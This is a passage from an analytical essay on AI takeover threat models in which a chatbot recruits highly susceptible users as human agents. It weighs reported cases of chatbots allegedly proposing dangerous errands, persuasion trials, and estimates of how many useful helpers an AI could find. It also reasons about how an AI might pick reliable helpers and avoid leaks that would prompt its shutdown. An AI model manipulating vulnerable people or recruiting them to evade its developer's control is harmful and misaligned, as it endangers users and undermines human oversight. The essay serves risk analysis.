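The outcome was far worse than in Doral, but the case is weaker evidence of obedience. A chatbot that convinces a man that his mother is plotting against him may share the blame for what he does to her, but it has not told him what to do. He might have responded by moving out or calling the police. Gavalas's chatbot allegedly gave him a place to go, a target and a task, and he went there.

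### Proposing, endorsing and informing

News coverage often groups very different cases because each involves a chatbot and a violent death. O'Brien's story, for example, also mentions Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old who killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026 and then died by suicide. OpenAI had identified her ChatGPT account the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered alerting the police. It banned the account, but she opened another. The company therefore saw signs of danger months before the attack, but this is not evidence that ChatGPT suggested the attack, approved of it or helped with it.

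A chatbot can contribute to an act in at least three ways:

- **It can propose the act.** The user had no such plan until the chatbot suggested one, as Gemini allegedly did with the trip to Doral.
- **It can endorse the user's own plan.** Chatbots sometimes did something like this in Moore and colleagues' logs when users expressed violent thoughts.
- **It can supply information to someone already set on violence.** Here the user is directing the chatbot, and might have found the same information elsewhere.

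Only cases in which the chatbot proposed the action are direct evidence that a chatbot can get someone to do what it chooses. A chatbot's endorsement can matter a great deal if the user is hesitating, but the plan is still the user's. Information from a chatbot may make an attack easier or deadlier without changing what the attacker wants.

One conversation can include endorsement, information and a proposal. Gemini endorsed Gavalas's fears about the car outside his house, which he apparently already suspected. It gave him information when it supplied the location of a real storage centre. Its instruction to go there and intercept a truck was a proposal, if the lawsuit quotes the logs fairly. Even then, the published excerpts don't show who first had the idea that Xia needed a body. If it was Gavalas, Gemini was filling in the details of his quest, and the case is somewhat closer to endorsement.

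Brooks is a useful comparison because his full transcript survives. The table asks the same four questions about each person.

| Case | Who first proposed the act? | Did the chatbot give specific instructions? | How far did the person go? | What stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavalas, trips to Doral | Gemini, according to the lawsuit | Yes, according to the lawsuit | Went there armed, then returned two days later | There was no truck and no robot |
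| Soelberg | Unknown | None reported | Killed his mother and himself | Nothing |
| Van Rootselaar | Unknown | None reported | Killed eight people and died by suicide | Nothing; a ban on one account failed |
| Brooks, warnings to the authorities | ChatGPT | Yes, and it drafted the documents | Sent the warnings | Nothing, though Gemini later helped to end the belief |

No company's safeguard prevented the act in any of the four cases. In Doral, there was no attack because Gemini had made up the target. That was luck, and it would not help if a chatbot sent a user after a real person.

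In the two cases with the best evidence that a chatbot proposed what the user did, nobody else was hurt. With only four cases, this may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to judge a chatbot's power to direct people by how severe the outcome was.

### Why there is no rate of compliance

The compliance rate is the number of people who did what a chatbot proposed, divided by the number who received such a proposal. Neither number is known, and news reports of people who complied are not enough to establish the rate. Suppose five people acted on dangerous proposals and all five cases were reported. The rate would be one in two if ten people had received such proposals, but one in 10,000 if 50,000 had.

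Reporters and lawyers learn of these cases because someone was harmed. A user who ignores a chatbot's order to drive to a warehouse has no reason to call a newspaper, so the published cases make obedience look much more common than it is.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because people who carry out a strange but harmless errand for a chatbot are unlikely to make the news. The trips to Doral became public only because Gavalas died and his father searched his computer. If he had recovered, as Brooks and Tan did, perhaps nobody else would have heard that he waited one afternoon for a truck that didn't come. We therefore can't tell from the known cases whether there have been many such trips or almost none.

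The known cases are also not independent of one another. According to the Online Journalism Awards, a tip from a Greenwich resident led reporters to Soelberg, and coverage of his case then brought in the tip about Gavalas. Edelson represents both families, as well as the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide they blame on ChatGPT. A reporter or lawyer who becomes known for one kind of case will hear about more like it, so these cases may look more typical than they are.

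Each account is also selective. The Miami Herald notes that the lawsuit does not include full transcripts. The family's lawyers naturally quote the worst messages, and Google mentions the crisis lines. Someone with all 2,000 pages could list every instruction Gemini gave and check which ones Gavalas followed. This would show how often one man complied over about seven weeks, which would be more informative than more news coverage, but nobody has published such a count.

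AI companies hold enough conversations to try this on a larger scale, much as Anthropic did when it looked for realised harm in Claude conversations. Compliance would still be hard to measure, because users may stop typing whether or not they follow a suggestion. Researchers could instead ask volunteers to run a harmless errand for a chatbot and count how many do it. But volunteers in a safe experiment are a poor guide to what a man will do when he believes his wife is trapped in a warehouse.

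## Does a small susceptible share make average persuadability irrelevant?

Nobody knows how often people would carry out the kind of risky errand that Gemini allegedly gave Gavalas. But the rate could be very low, and an AI with hundreds of millions of users might still find all the help it needed. That is the main idea of the tail argument, which several writers have put forward in different forms. Step by step, it goes like this:

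1. An AI may have a goal that it can reach only if people do things for it.
2. People differ greatly in how far a chatbot can change their beliefs and actions, and a few are far more responsive than the average user.
3. A popular chatbot has so many users that even a tiny share of them is a large number of people.
4. Some of those people would do what the AI asked and would have the skills and access that the task requires.
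5. A few such people are enough.
6. So it hardly matters how persuadable the average person is.

The Brooks and Gavalas cases are fairly good evidence that a few people respond far more than the average user, and the claim about large numbers is simple arithmetic. The weakest step is the claim that a few people are enough, which is true for only some goals. The conclusion also needs the unstated assumption that the number of very responsive people doesn't depend on how persuadable everyone else is.

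### Who makes the argument

People who think an AI could act through humans disagree about how many it would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has argued that an AI could take over the world by persuading people to do its bidding. Humans would do the fighting, the research and the accounting, and it would look as if one group of people had conquered the rest. In a second scenario, the AI has no goals. People use persuasion tools on themselves to become firmer believers in an ideology they already hold, and a dogmatic faction grows up around each ideology. Kokotajlo thinks that even an effect of a few percentage points could change society a great deal. This supports the claim that an AI could act through people, but it hardly supports the tail argument's conclusion that average persuadability is irrelevant, since much of the change he describes comes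 from small effects on many ordinary people.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a post on LessWrong, describes a scenario in which an AI cannot safely seize power by force, so it wins people over instead. According to the post, history suggests that perhaps 25 to 30 per cent of the public will readily switch to fanatical new beliefs. These people would give the AI a base of support, institutions would start to cater to them, and the rest of society would follow out of conviction or self-interest.

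The post gives no source for the 25 to 30 per cent. Even the lower figure is more than 350 times the 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users whom OpenAI flagged for possible psychosis or mania, so the known delusion cases cannot support the estimate. The post describes its own view as very uncertain, and its scenario requires AI to stay at a moderate level of ability for a long time, with one system well ahead of the others. It also accepts that society could discredit a movement made up only of fanatics, so the AI would need a message for more sceptical people too, which contradicts the claim that a few highly susceptible users are enough.

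*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* comes closest to the argument above. Its author treats "AI psychosis" as proof that existing chatbots can already sway some adults, and expects a superintelligent AI to recruit "vast hordes" of helpers. Such an AI could back many people at once and concentrate on those who made progress, so it could succeed even with a high rate of failure. But the author also questions whether the AI would need hordes at first, and suggests that it could start by winning over the head of an AI company whose models write code that runs almost everywhere and whose chatbot reaches close to a billion people.

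An AI that relies on a few highly susceptible users can use whoever responds, but if it needs a particular person, such as a company's chief executive, it has to persuade that person, who may not be susceptible.

### How many people would be left?

A simple formula gives the number of human agents an AI could find:

A = N × s × r × c

N is the number of users the AI reaches, and s is the share of them who are susceptible. r is the share of susceptible users who would act when asked, and c is the share of those willing users who also have the necessary skill and access. N is set at 800 million, the number of weekly ChatGPT users in late 2025. Estimates of how common AI-associated delusions are give a rough range for s. The last column assumes that r and c are both 1 per cent.

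| Susceptible share (s) | Susceptible people | People left after r and c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 | About 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 8 |
| 0.07% | 560,000 | 56 |

The values of r and c are only illustrations, because nobody has measured either. They also affect the result more than s does. The highest estimate of s is 70 times the lowest, but if r and c could each lie anywhere between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the result could vary by a factor of 10,000. The 80,000 people in the middle row might then yield anywhere from 0.08 human agents, which means probably none, to 800. Better data on how common AI delusions are would therefore narrow the answer only a little.

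The numbers in the last column are also averages. The exact figure in the top row is 0.8, so if people's responses are independent, there is a 45 per cent chance that nobody suitable exists.

A handful might still be enough for some purposes. One commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* thinks that five slightly above-average people with different skills would be formidable if they trusted each other through the same AI. The eight people in the middle row could form such a team if they had the right mix of skills.

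Delusion rates are a poor substitute for s because a person with a delusion may not take orders from anyone, and people can work for a persona without being ill. The true share probably also depends on the request. Brooks wrote to the authorities at ChatGPT's suggestion, but that doesn't mean he would have driven to a warehouse with knives.

The share of the general population with a given skill is not a safe estimate of c, because the people who respond to a chatbot may be unusual. The same commenter remarks that the most useful recruits, such as engineers and security experts, seem surprisingly resistant to emotional attachment to AI. Of the people the commenter had come across who were in love with a chatbot, most were older and about four-fifths were women. This is one person's impression from reading posts online. But if people with the right access were only a tenth as likely to be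 susceptible as everyone else, the eight people in the middle row would become fewer than one. This estimate doesn't cover how good their help would be.

### The cost of asking

The formula also ignores the risk that people will report the AI's requests. Suppose an AI asked all 80,000 people in the middle row to do something alarming. If 1 per cent agreed, 79,200 would not. If just one in a thousand of those told the company or a journalist, there would be about 79 reports. Even enthusiastic users tell others, as Brooks did when he sent screenshots to four friends.

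An AI that could recognise the most responsive people would need to ask far fewer people. It might be able to recognise them among users who have been talking to it for weeks. But it could hardly identify in advance the people whose susceptibility depends on bad luck early in a conversation, as in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* discusses a similar objection from a friend of its author, who argues that society can't be taken over as suddenly as a hacked computer because people notice strange events and push back. The reply is that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and that an AI could also survive repeated failures. But unlike Lenin's opponents, a chatbot's developer can retrain it or replace it with a newer version, and each failed attempt at recruitment would give the developer a reason to do so. The reply is stronger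 for an AI whose attempts look harmless, or for a downloaded model that nobody can recall.

### Any people or particular people?

The argument that a few highly susceptible users are enough is strongest for tasks that almost anyone could do. If an AI needs someone to post a text or rent an office, a willing person in Ontario is as useful as one in Florida, so having more users increases its chances of finding someone.

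Other tasks require a particular person's cooperation. Suppose that only 100 people hold the access an AI needs, such as the authority to change a company's security settings, and that 1 person in 10,000 is susceptible. The chance that at least one of the 100 is susceptible is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100 ≈ 1 per cent.

The 80,000 other susceptible users make no difference, because none of them has the access. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 7,000 people would need access for an even chance that at least one of them is susceptible. At the highest rate in the table, 0.07 per cent, the chance for a group of 100 rises to about 7 per cent, without accounting for whether the person would act. If the task needs two of the 100 to cooperate, the chance of finding two susceptible people at the 1 in 10,000 rate is about 1 in 20,000, assuming that one person's susceptibility is independent of another's.

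An AI that could wait would have better odds if susceptibility is partly temporary. If a different 1 in 10,000 people became susceptible each year, the chance that at least one of the 100 would become susceptible within ten years would be nearly 10 per cent.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that the heads of AI companies are far more susceptible than most people, because they got their jobs partly by expecting AI to turn out well and are biased towards things they helped to create. If so, the figure of 1 in 10,000 is too low for them. With ten such leaders, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being susceptible, the chance of at least one is again nearly 10 per cent. But the post offers only personal impressions as evidence. Being optimistic about AI is also very different from obeying it, and a chief executive has colleagues, a board and regulators who may object.

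*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* argues that winning over a few powerful people, which another proponent considers the easiest route, would be too risky for an AI without broad public support. If the AI won over only some of the people in charge of it, the company might split, and alarmed outsiders might then have the AI shut down.

A susceptible person without access might also approach someone who has it. Another commenter suggests that an AI could find a charismatic person and get them to do the persuading. Its success would then depend on that person's friends and colleagues, most of whom would be about as persuadable as average. An official or engineer whom an AI approaches directly because of their job is also most likely to be about as persuadable as other people. Average persuadability therefore matters a great deal for tasks like these.

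### Goals that need many people

Some goals need the consent of large numbers of ordinary people. In an election with 30 million voters, 0.07 per cent is 21,000 people. That could decide an extremely close race, but an AI that changed the vote of one person in a hundred would gain 300,000 votes. The 25 per cent base in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* would be 7.5 million people.

Courts, parliaments and company boards also usually need a majority to act, and the other members can outvote or remove a single devoted member. Broad changes in public opinion, such as acceptance of legal rights for AI, require even more people.

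A small group can sometimes sway a decision when there is little opposition, as the campaign for GPT-4o did in August 2025. To overcome serious opposition, an AI would need many more people, and whether it could recruit them would depend largely on how persuadable the average person is.

### The average and the tail are connected

Even if a task needs only a few people, and any highly susceptible person will do, average persuadability could still matter because it may affect how many such people there are.

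Suppose that susceptibility follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that a chatbot can direct only people more than 4 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average. About 3.2 people per 100,000 are that far out, or roughly 25,000 of 800 million users. If a more persuasive model then shifts everyone up by 0.3 standard deviations, the typical user changes only modestly, responding about as strongly as someone at the 62nd percentile did before. But the share of people beyond the same threshold more than triples, to 10.8 per 100,000, or about 86,000 users.

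On a bell curve, a change in the average matters most for the people in the tail. A company that noticed a small rise in its model's average persuasiveness would therefore have reason to expect a much larger proportional rise in the number of extreme cases.

However, the tail can also grow when the average stays the same. If responses became 10 per cent more spread out around an unchanged average, the share beyond the threshold would rise to nearly 14 per 100,000, more than the shift in the average produced. A feature such as long-term memory might conceivably spread responses out in this way if it had little effect on most users but a large effect on those who talk to a chatbot all day.

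There is also no particular reason to think susceptibility follows a bell curve. If the tail consists mainly of people who are ill or haven't slept, they may form a separate group whose size has little to do with how the average person responds to a political argument. Average persuadability would then be a poor guide to the tail, as the argument's proponents believe. Choosing between these possibilities would require data on how individuals differ, which most persuasion research was not designed to collect.

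### What persuasion trials measure

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest persuasion study so far, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, then rated the statement again. The researchers compared the average final rating with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

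The average effect across the tested conditions was 9.4 points, and the estimated effect of the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions was 15.9 points. In a follow-up with people who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points. The most persuasive conversations were usually those with the most factual claims.

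These are good measurements of average persuadability, but we can learn very little about the tail from them. An average of 9.4 points could mean that most people moved by about 9 points, or that one person in ten moved by 94 and the rest didn't move at all. The truth is surely somewhere in between. Rare cases would be almost invisible even in a study this large. If 1 person in 10,000 is in the susceptible tail, the study included about eight of them, spread across 19 models. If each of them had moved by 80 points, the overall average would have risen by less than a hundredth of a point.

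One result does hint that a model's average persuasiveness and its effect on highly susceptible users can move together. When the researchers directly compared two versions of GPT-4o, the one from 27 March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024. Lopez suspects that the March update started the burst of spiral personas in April 2025. This could be a coincidence, and Lopez's timing rests on a search of public posts. The update may also have changed the model's manner in ways that mattered more to those users than its skill in political argument.

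Models have since become more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. In the first two studies, AI shifted opinions by 13.9 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, and none of the 275 people in those studies appeared to be more persuasive than the AI. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

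AI therefore seems to win these contests largely by making more claims than a person can. In most delusional spirals, by contrast, the chatbot tends to agree with the user's own idea and build on it. A model could improve at one without improving at the other, which is another reason to be careful about using average persuadability to predict how the most susceptible users will respond.

The effects also faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversation, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. An AI would probably have to keep talking to someone to have a lasting influence over them. People in a spiral do keep talking, often for hours a day, whereas these participants had short conversations with a stranger.

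*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by Anna Gausen of the UK's AI Security Institute, covers the institute's trials, which have involved nearly 100,000 people. Gausen stresses that influence depends on the person's susceptibility, the length of exposure and the context, so tests of a model by itself cannot measure it.

One of the institute's trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), examined individual responses. About 2,000 people talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and the researchers adjusted its internal workings to vary how much it behaved like a friend. For 23 per cent of participants, the chatbot became less enjoyable over the month but harder to part with, which the researchers interpret as a sign of dependency. About 45 per cent came to both like it and want it more.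 An average across the two groups would have hidden this difference.

The trial also found that after a month, people who used the friendlier versions scored about 5 points higher on belief that AI is really conscious than people who used the more distant ones. There was no clear difference after a single session. But 23 per cent is too large a share to be the small, highly susceptible group, and feeling sad when a chatbot goes away is very different from carrying out tasks for it. The sample came from the general population, and the researchers warn that vulnerable users may respond differently.

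### Who is missing from the trials

At-risk people are often absent from chatbot trials, more so from health trials than from political ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues required participants to be adults, be fluent in English and pass a short writing test, and they describe no mental health screening. Some susceptible people probably took part unnoticed, but someone in the middle of a spiral is unlikely to be filling in paid surveys.

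Trials that come closer to the conditions of a spiral tend to exclude the people most likely to have one:

- *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a trial of a mental health chatbot, excluded people with psychotic disorders or active suicidal thoughts.
- *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), in which people discussed mild mental health problems with a chatbot modelled on themselves, excluded anyone with severe problems or with suicidal or homicidal thoughts. Only 271 of the 1,300 people screened were eligible, although some failed for other reasons, such as having no mental health concerns.
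- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) excluded everyone with a known mental health disorder.

The exclusions are ethically sensible, and none of these studies aimed to measure persuasion. But the exclusions leave a gap in the evidence that the tail argument depends on. Google DeepMind's persuasion trials have the same gap. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and left vulnerable groups, companionship and romance to future work.

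### From agreeing to acting

An AI that needs human agents needs people to act, and changing their minds may not be enough. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in the UK to consider signing a real petition after a short conversation. Signatures counted only if people entered their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

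Instructing the chatbot to give facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but gained the fewest signatures. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects across versions of the chatbot, but they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. If attitudes and actions are this loosely connected, the 9.4 points in the largest trial are a poor guide to r, the share of susceptible people who would act. This partly supports the proponents of the tail argument, because most research on average persuadability has measured attitudes, while their argument depends on actions.

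In the first experiment, the chatbot raised petition signing, which takes a minute or so, by 12.8 points. When participants could also earn money for the cause by clicking up to 100 times, the chatbot added only 2.3 clicks. That effect came partly from a single petition and was not statistically significant without it. Driving for 90 minutes to a storage centre takes much more effort than clicking a mouse.

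Akbulut and colleagues got similarly uneven results when they compared conversations with Google's Gemini 3 Pro to one-sided information cards. On public policy, the conversations made people more likely to change their minds and to offer to sign a petition, but not significantly more likely to donate part of their bonus. In a simulated investment task, the conversations led people to stake more real money. On health supplements, the model changed some people's minds when instructed to manipulate them, but had no significant effect on either measured action. So whether a changed mind leads to action seems to depend heavily on the subject and on what the person has to give up.

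People can be much more compliant when the suggestion is for their own benefit. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships reported following its advice. More than 60 per cent reported following it even when the advice had serious consequences or was hard to reverse.

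That looks like a very high value of r, but 59.5 per cent of a control group who had only chatted about their hobbies also reported following the chatbot's advice. The measure must therefore include some very easy suggestions, and it relies on self-reports. Software also removed potentially harmful advice before anyone saw it, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not study intensive use or people in crisis. The result shows that many people will act on a chatbot's suggestion if it seems to be in their interest. That finding does not extend to an errand that serves only the AI, unless the user believes it serves them too. Brooks thought he was protecting the world's computer systems, and Gavalas apparently thought he was rescuing his wife.

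A task with many steps is also harder to complete than a single request. If a person has an 80 per cent chance of carrying out each of ten steps, their chance of completing all ten is only about 11 per cent. Even Gavalas seems to have followed only some of Gemini's alleged instructions. A value of r that is realistic for one letter may be far too high for a plan lasting several weeks.

A more worrying finding from the petition experiments is that the chatbot changed attitudes mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, but increased signing mostly among those who already did. In a short trial, this limits what a chatbot can achieve, because it has to find people who already agree with it. In a long spiral, it can spend weeks helping to build the belief before it proposes any action, and by then the user is already a supporter. No trial has followed the same people from forming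 a belief to acting on it.

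## How useful would deluded or highly susceptible people be to an AI?

Even if an AI could find eight people willing to act for it, the middle estimate in the calculation above, they might be of little use. One could forget the task, another could tell a sister about it, and a third might lack the skill.

A human agent's usefulness depends on six things. The person must be willing to attempt the task and reliable enough to do it as asked and on time. They need the skills it requires and access that a stranger would lack, such as a building pass or a bank account in good standing. Many tasks also require discretion, since relatives, employers or the police might intervene. If the work takes months, the AI's influence over the person has to last that long.

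Few tasks need all six of these, but strength in one rarely makes up for weakness in another. For example, a devoted follower without a pass can't open a locked door.

| Kind of help | What it needs most | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Posting and advocacy | Willingness, lasting influence | Access, discretion |
| Money and accounts | Access, some discretion | Competence, lasting influence |
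| Simple errands | Reliability for a few hours | Competence, lasting influence |
| Skilled work | Competence, reliability, lasting influence, often access | Depends on the job |
| Violence | Willingness, discretion, some competence | Lasting influence, if one attempt is enough |

Susceptible users have already given the first kind of help freely. The people who pasted their chatbots' manifestos into Reddit needed only a phone and some persistence, and many continued for months. Each person probably helps only a little, though, because a language model can write the posts itself. The person mainly adds a real account with a history, and perhaps some friends who trust them.

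### Do people obey the voices they hear?

The closest well-studied parallel to an order from a chatbot is a command hallucination, in which someone with psychosis hears a voice telling them to do something. *Clinical Correlates of Compliance, Appeasement and Resistance in Command Hallucinations* (Medas and Georgiades, 2026) reviews 56 studies of how people respond. It cites one in which 48 per cent of people who heard commands obeyed fully, 31 per cent obeyed in part or did something milder to placate the voice, and 21 per cent resisted.

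The obedience rate was nearly half, but it depends heavily on the command. In one of the reviewed studies, researchers interviewed 26 people who had heard voices for at least two years. Fourteen voices gave only mild commands, and people fully obeyed 13 of those voices. The other twelve gave life-threatening commands, and everyone was resisting those commands when interviewed. Ten of these twelve also gave mild commands, which people obeyed at least occasionally, perhaps to placate the voice.

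Interviews can't include anyone who obeyed a life-threatening command and died, so these figures probably overstate how often patients resist. Some patients do carry out dangerous commands. *The COMMAND trial of cognitive therapy for harmful compliance with command hallucinations* notes that those who have recently caused serious harm on a voice's orders are at high risk of doing so again within 18 months.

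Whether people obey a voice depends heavily on what they believe about it. *The COMMAND trial of cognitive therapy to prevent harmful compliance*, which had 197 patients, found that the best predictor of harmful obedience was a belief that the voice was all-powerful. In a smaller study of 35 inpatients, those who thought their voice meant well were more likely to obey it, even when the command was severe. They were also more willing to hurt themselves than to hurt others.

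Users usually think of a chatbot as friendly, and some come to think it knows everything, so they might obey it more readily than a patient obeys a hostile voice. A chatbot can also answer objections. But a user can close the app, which a patient can't do with a voice. Many of the patients in these studies had also been ill for more than ten years, unlike most people in a spiral. The rates therefore can't be applied directly to chatbots, though the gap in obedience between mild and severe commands may well carry over. Such a gap fits what we know of Gavalas, who reportedly drove to Doral twice but doesn't seem to have followed Gemini's alleged advice to buy guns illegally.

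Even for voices, the overall effect on behaviour is unclear. *Suicide risk in schizophrenia* describes an early controlled study that found no significant difference in suicidal or violent acts between patients who heard commands and those who didn't, and later results conflict. People who obey a voice may often be at risk even without it.

### Moving money for someone who doesn't exist

Romance fraud is a better guide to people who are convinced of something false but otherwise well. The fraudster courts a victim online under an invented identity and then asks for money. Some victims later become "money mules", who pass stolen money through their own bank accounts.

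*Laundering Love*, a thesis on how this happens, analysed more than 134,000 text messages between three fraudsters and 22 victims. Three of the victims knowingly helped to launder money, and their conversations contained 87 per cent of the messages. They averaged about 39,000 messages each, compared with about 900 for each of the other 19. Long conversations may have made these victims more compliant, or the fraudsters may simply have kept writing to the people who were already helping.

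Either way, people had to write a large share of those messages by hand. A chatbot could carry on thousands of such conversations at once for very little money, so an AI might get help from people whom a human fraudster would abandon as too much work.

The three victims also knew their actions were illegal. According to the thesis, a person can recognise the crime and still refuse to believe that the relationship is a fraud, and some may prefer breaking the law to being lonely again. This matters for the tail argument because it means a person can make a clear-headed decision to help for the sake of somebody who doesn't exist.

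Three out of 22 is 14 per cent. The Times Free Press reports an estimate from the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, that 20 to 30 per cent of romance-fraud victims served as money mules in 2018. Both figures are far above the earlier calculation's assumption that 1 per cent of susceptible people would act. But they cover only people whose deception had gone far enough for someone to notice, and leave out everyone who stopped replying after a day or two. The 22 victims are also too few for a reliable rate.

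Money mules don't usually last long. For the UK Home Office, Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues (2026), in *Lived experiences of money muling*, surveyed 208 people who had all said in a screening test that they might be willing to move money for someone. Ninety-nine had done so. In 80 per cent of cases, the request came from someone they knew, online or in person. About a third of the activities happened only once, and most involvement lasted less than a month. It ended when a friend voiced doubts, a bank froze the account, the police stepped in, or the recruiter stopped writing.

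A month may be long enough for the criminals. A money mule needs an account and some trust in the person asking, but no special skill. Of those who had moved money, 30 per cent reported no consequences. For others, the consequences were severe. AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes a 71-year-old woman awaiting trial on 19 felony charges. An AI trying to move money could probably use susceptible people in much the same way, but human fraudsters can already do this with a phone and enough patience.

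### Lone attackers and organised groups

Research on terrorism gives some indication of whether organisers want mentally ill recruits, because it covers both people who act alone and people who belong to an organisation. *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, which pools the results of many earlier studies, puts terrorists' lifetime rate of mental disorder close to that of the general population. Lone attackers had significantly higher rates than all other terrorists combined, though their rates were still roughly what one would expect among the public.

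The difference is larger for illnesses that involve delusions. *Radicalisation in adolescents* cites a study in which 8 per cent of lone attackers had schizophrenia and 2 per cent had delusional disorder, higher rates than in organised groups or the general population. About 0.8 per cent of people in the UK have schizophrenia, according to *A multi-centre, randomised controlled trial of cognitive therapy to prevent harmful compliance*, so the rate among lone attackers was roughly ten times as high. This is compatible with the pooled results because "mental disorder" includes common conditions such as depression, which can hide a large difference in a rare one.

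One plausible explanation is that organised groups turn away people who seem unstable, because one careless member can get everyone arrested. If so, organisers who can choose their recruits see such people as a liability, and an AI might too. But illness also tends to isolate people, which could produce the same pattern even if no one judged how useful they were.

Some evidence suggests that terrorist groups do not select their members strictly. *Psychopathology of Young Terrorist Offenders, and the Interaction With Ideology and Grievances* found psychological problems in 77 per cent of young offenders and 69 per cent of adults who had committed their crimes with others. These figures cover only offenders with a forensic mental health report, roughly two-thirds of the total, and they count symptoms and personality traits as well as full disorders. Authorities may also be more likely to ask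 for a report when an offender seems to have psychological problems. The true rates could therefore be much lower, but evidently many groups accept people with such problems.

Lone attackers also differ from other people in ways that would affect their usefulness. *The Base Rate Study* compared them with 2,108 surveyed members of the public and found that they were more likely to be unemployed and to have a diagnosed mental disorder, a criminal record and poor self-control. They were also more likely to have served in the military, which might make them more competent, but an unemployed person with a criminal record is unlikely to have access to anything sensitive.

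An AI could do some of the planning that a lone attacker normally has to do, and it could deal with each person separately, so its human agents wouldn't have to get along with each other. Discretion would still be a problem, because a chatbot's human agent leaves a written record of every instruction on their own devices and the company's servers, where investigators can find it.

### What Aum Shinrikyo's scientists could and couldn't do

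The best-known case of skilled people working for a bizarre cause is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

That attack followed years of failure. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* explains that the sect set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, after a poor election result, and concentrated on biological weapons. Its attacks that year went unnoticed because the material was harmless. Another attempt, in 1993, led to complaints about a smell but no human injuries, though Aum did better with chemical weapons.

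Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary who led a long study of the sect, attributes part of the difference to practical experience. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas the chemical work was closer to what trained people already knew. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, his team drew on interviews with key members, some of them on death row.

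Aum's scientists were committed, and Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failures did not deter the sect. So people can hold very strange beliefs and still do organised technical work for years, which is strong evidence against treating every deluded helper as useless. The sect's biological programme also shows that devotion helps little when people lack practical experience. A modern AI could give much better written advice than Aum had, but it can't give people years of laboratory practice.

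A few converted chatbot users would have other disadvantages compared with Aum. The sect had its own laboratories, and its members worked together under leaders who could check on them. People who talk to a chatbot alone in different cities have none of this. Aum's members also shared their beliefs as a community, and they may have had more in common with ordinary converts than with psychiatric patients.

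### Too ill to help, or merely convinced?

A person in acute psychosis would make a poor assistant. Someone who hasn't slept for days and thinks the CIA is listening will probably struggle with a plan with several steps. They also tend to attract attention and may end up in hospital, as Tan did. Even without a hospital stay, the AI's influence may not last. Brooks believed in his discovery for less than three weeks, and the median episode reported to the Human Line lasted four months.

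Treatment weakens obedience as well, though not always quickly. Medas and Georgiades describe a trial of 38 patients who had all recently obeyed their voices. A year later, 14 per cent of those who had received cognitive therapy were still obeying or placating them, compared with 53 per cent of those who had received only the usual care. Some of the fall was likely anyway, because the researchers had chosen people who were doing badly at the start. Even after a year, about half of the patients in usual care were still giving in to their voices, so treatment might not weaken obedience soon enough to prevent a task if it takes only an afternoon.

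The most visibly ill people are also not representative of everyone who is highly susceptible. More than a quarter of the people in Alexander's cases had only become somewhat eccentric. Romance-fraud victims manage bank accounts, and Aum's scientists ran laboratories. A person who wrongly believes that a chatbot is conscious may still drive, program and keep secrets as well as before.

There is probably a trade-off between willingness and ability. Someone who is very ill may accept odder requests but be less able to carry them out. Someone who still has a job and a family can do more for an AI, but has more to lose and more people around who might talk them out of it. Nobody seems to have measured how well people in a delusional spiral can plan or keep secrets, so it is hard to say which of them would be most useful to an AI.

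Poor reliability would matter less for tasks where one success is enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the eight people has only a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. If their chances are independent and all of them try, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 34 per cent. But if each also has a 20 per cent chance of giving the plan away, the chance of at least one leak is about 83 per cent. Using many unreliable helpers therefore makes sense mainly when exposure would come too late to matter. If an early leak would lead the developer to shut the AI down, the AI would be better off relying on one careful person than on eight careless ones.

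### Hiring people who know nothing of the aim

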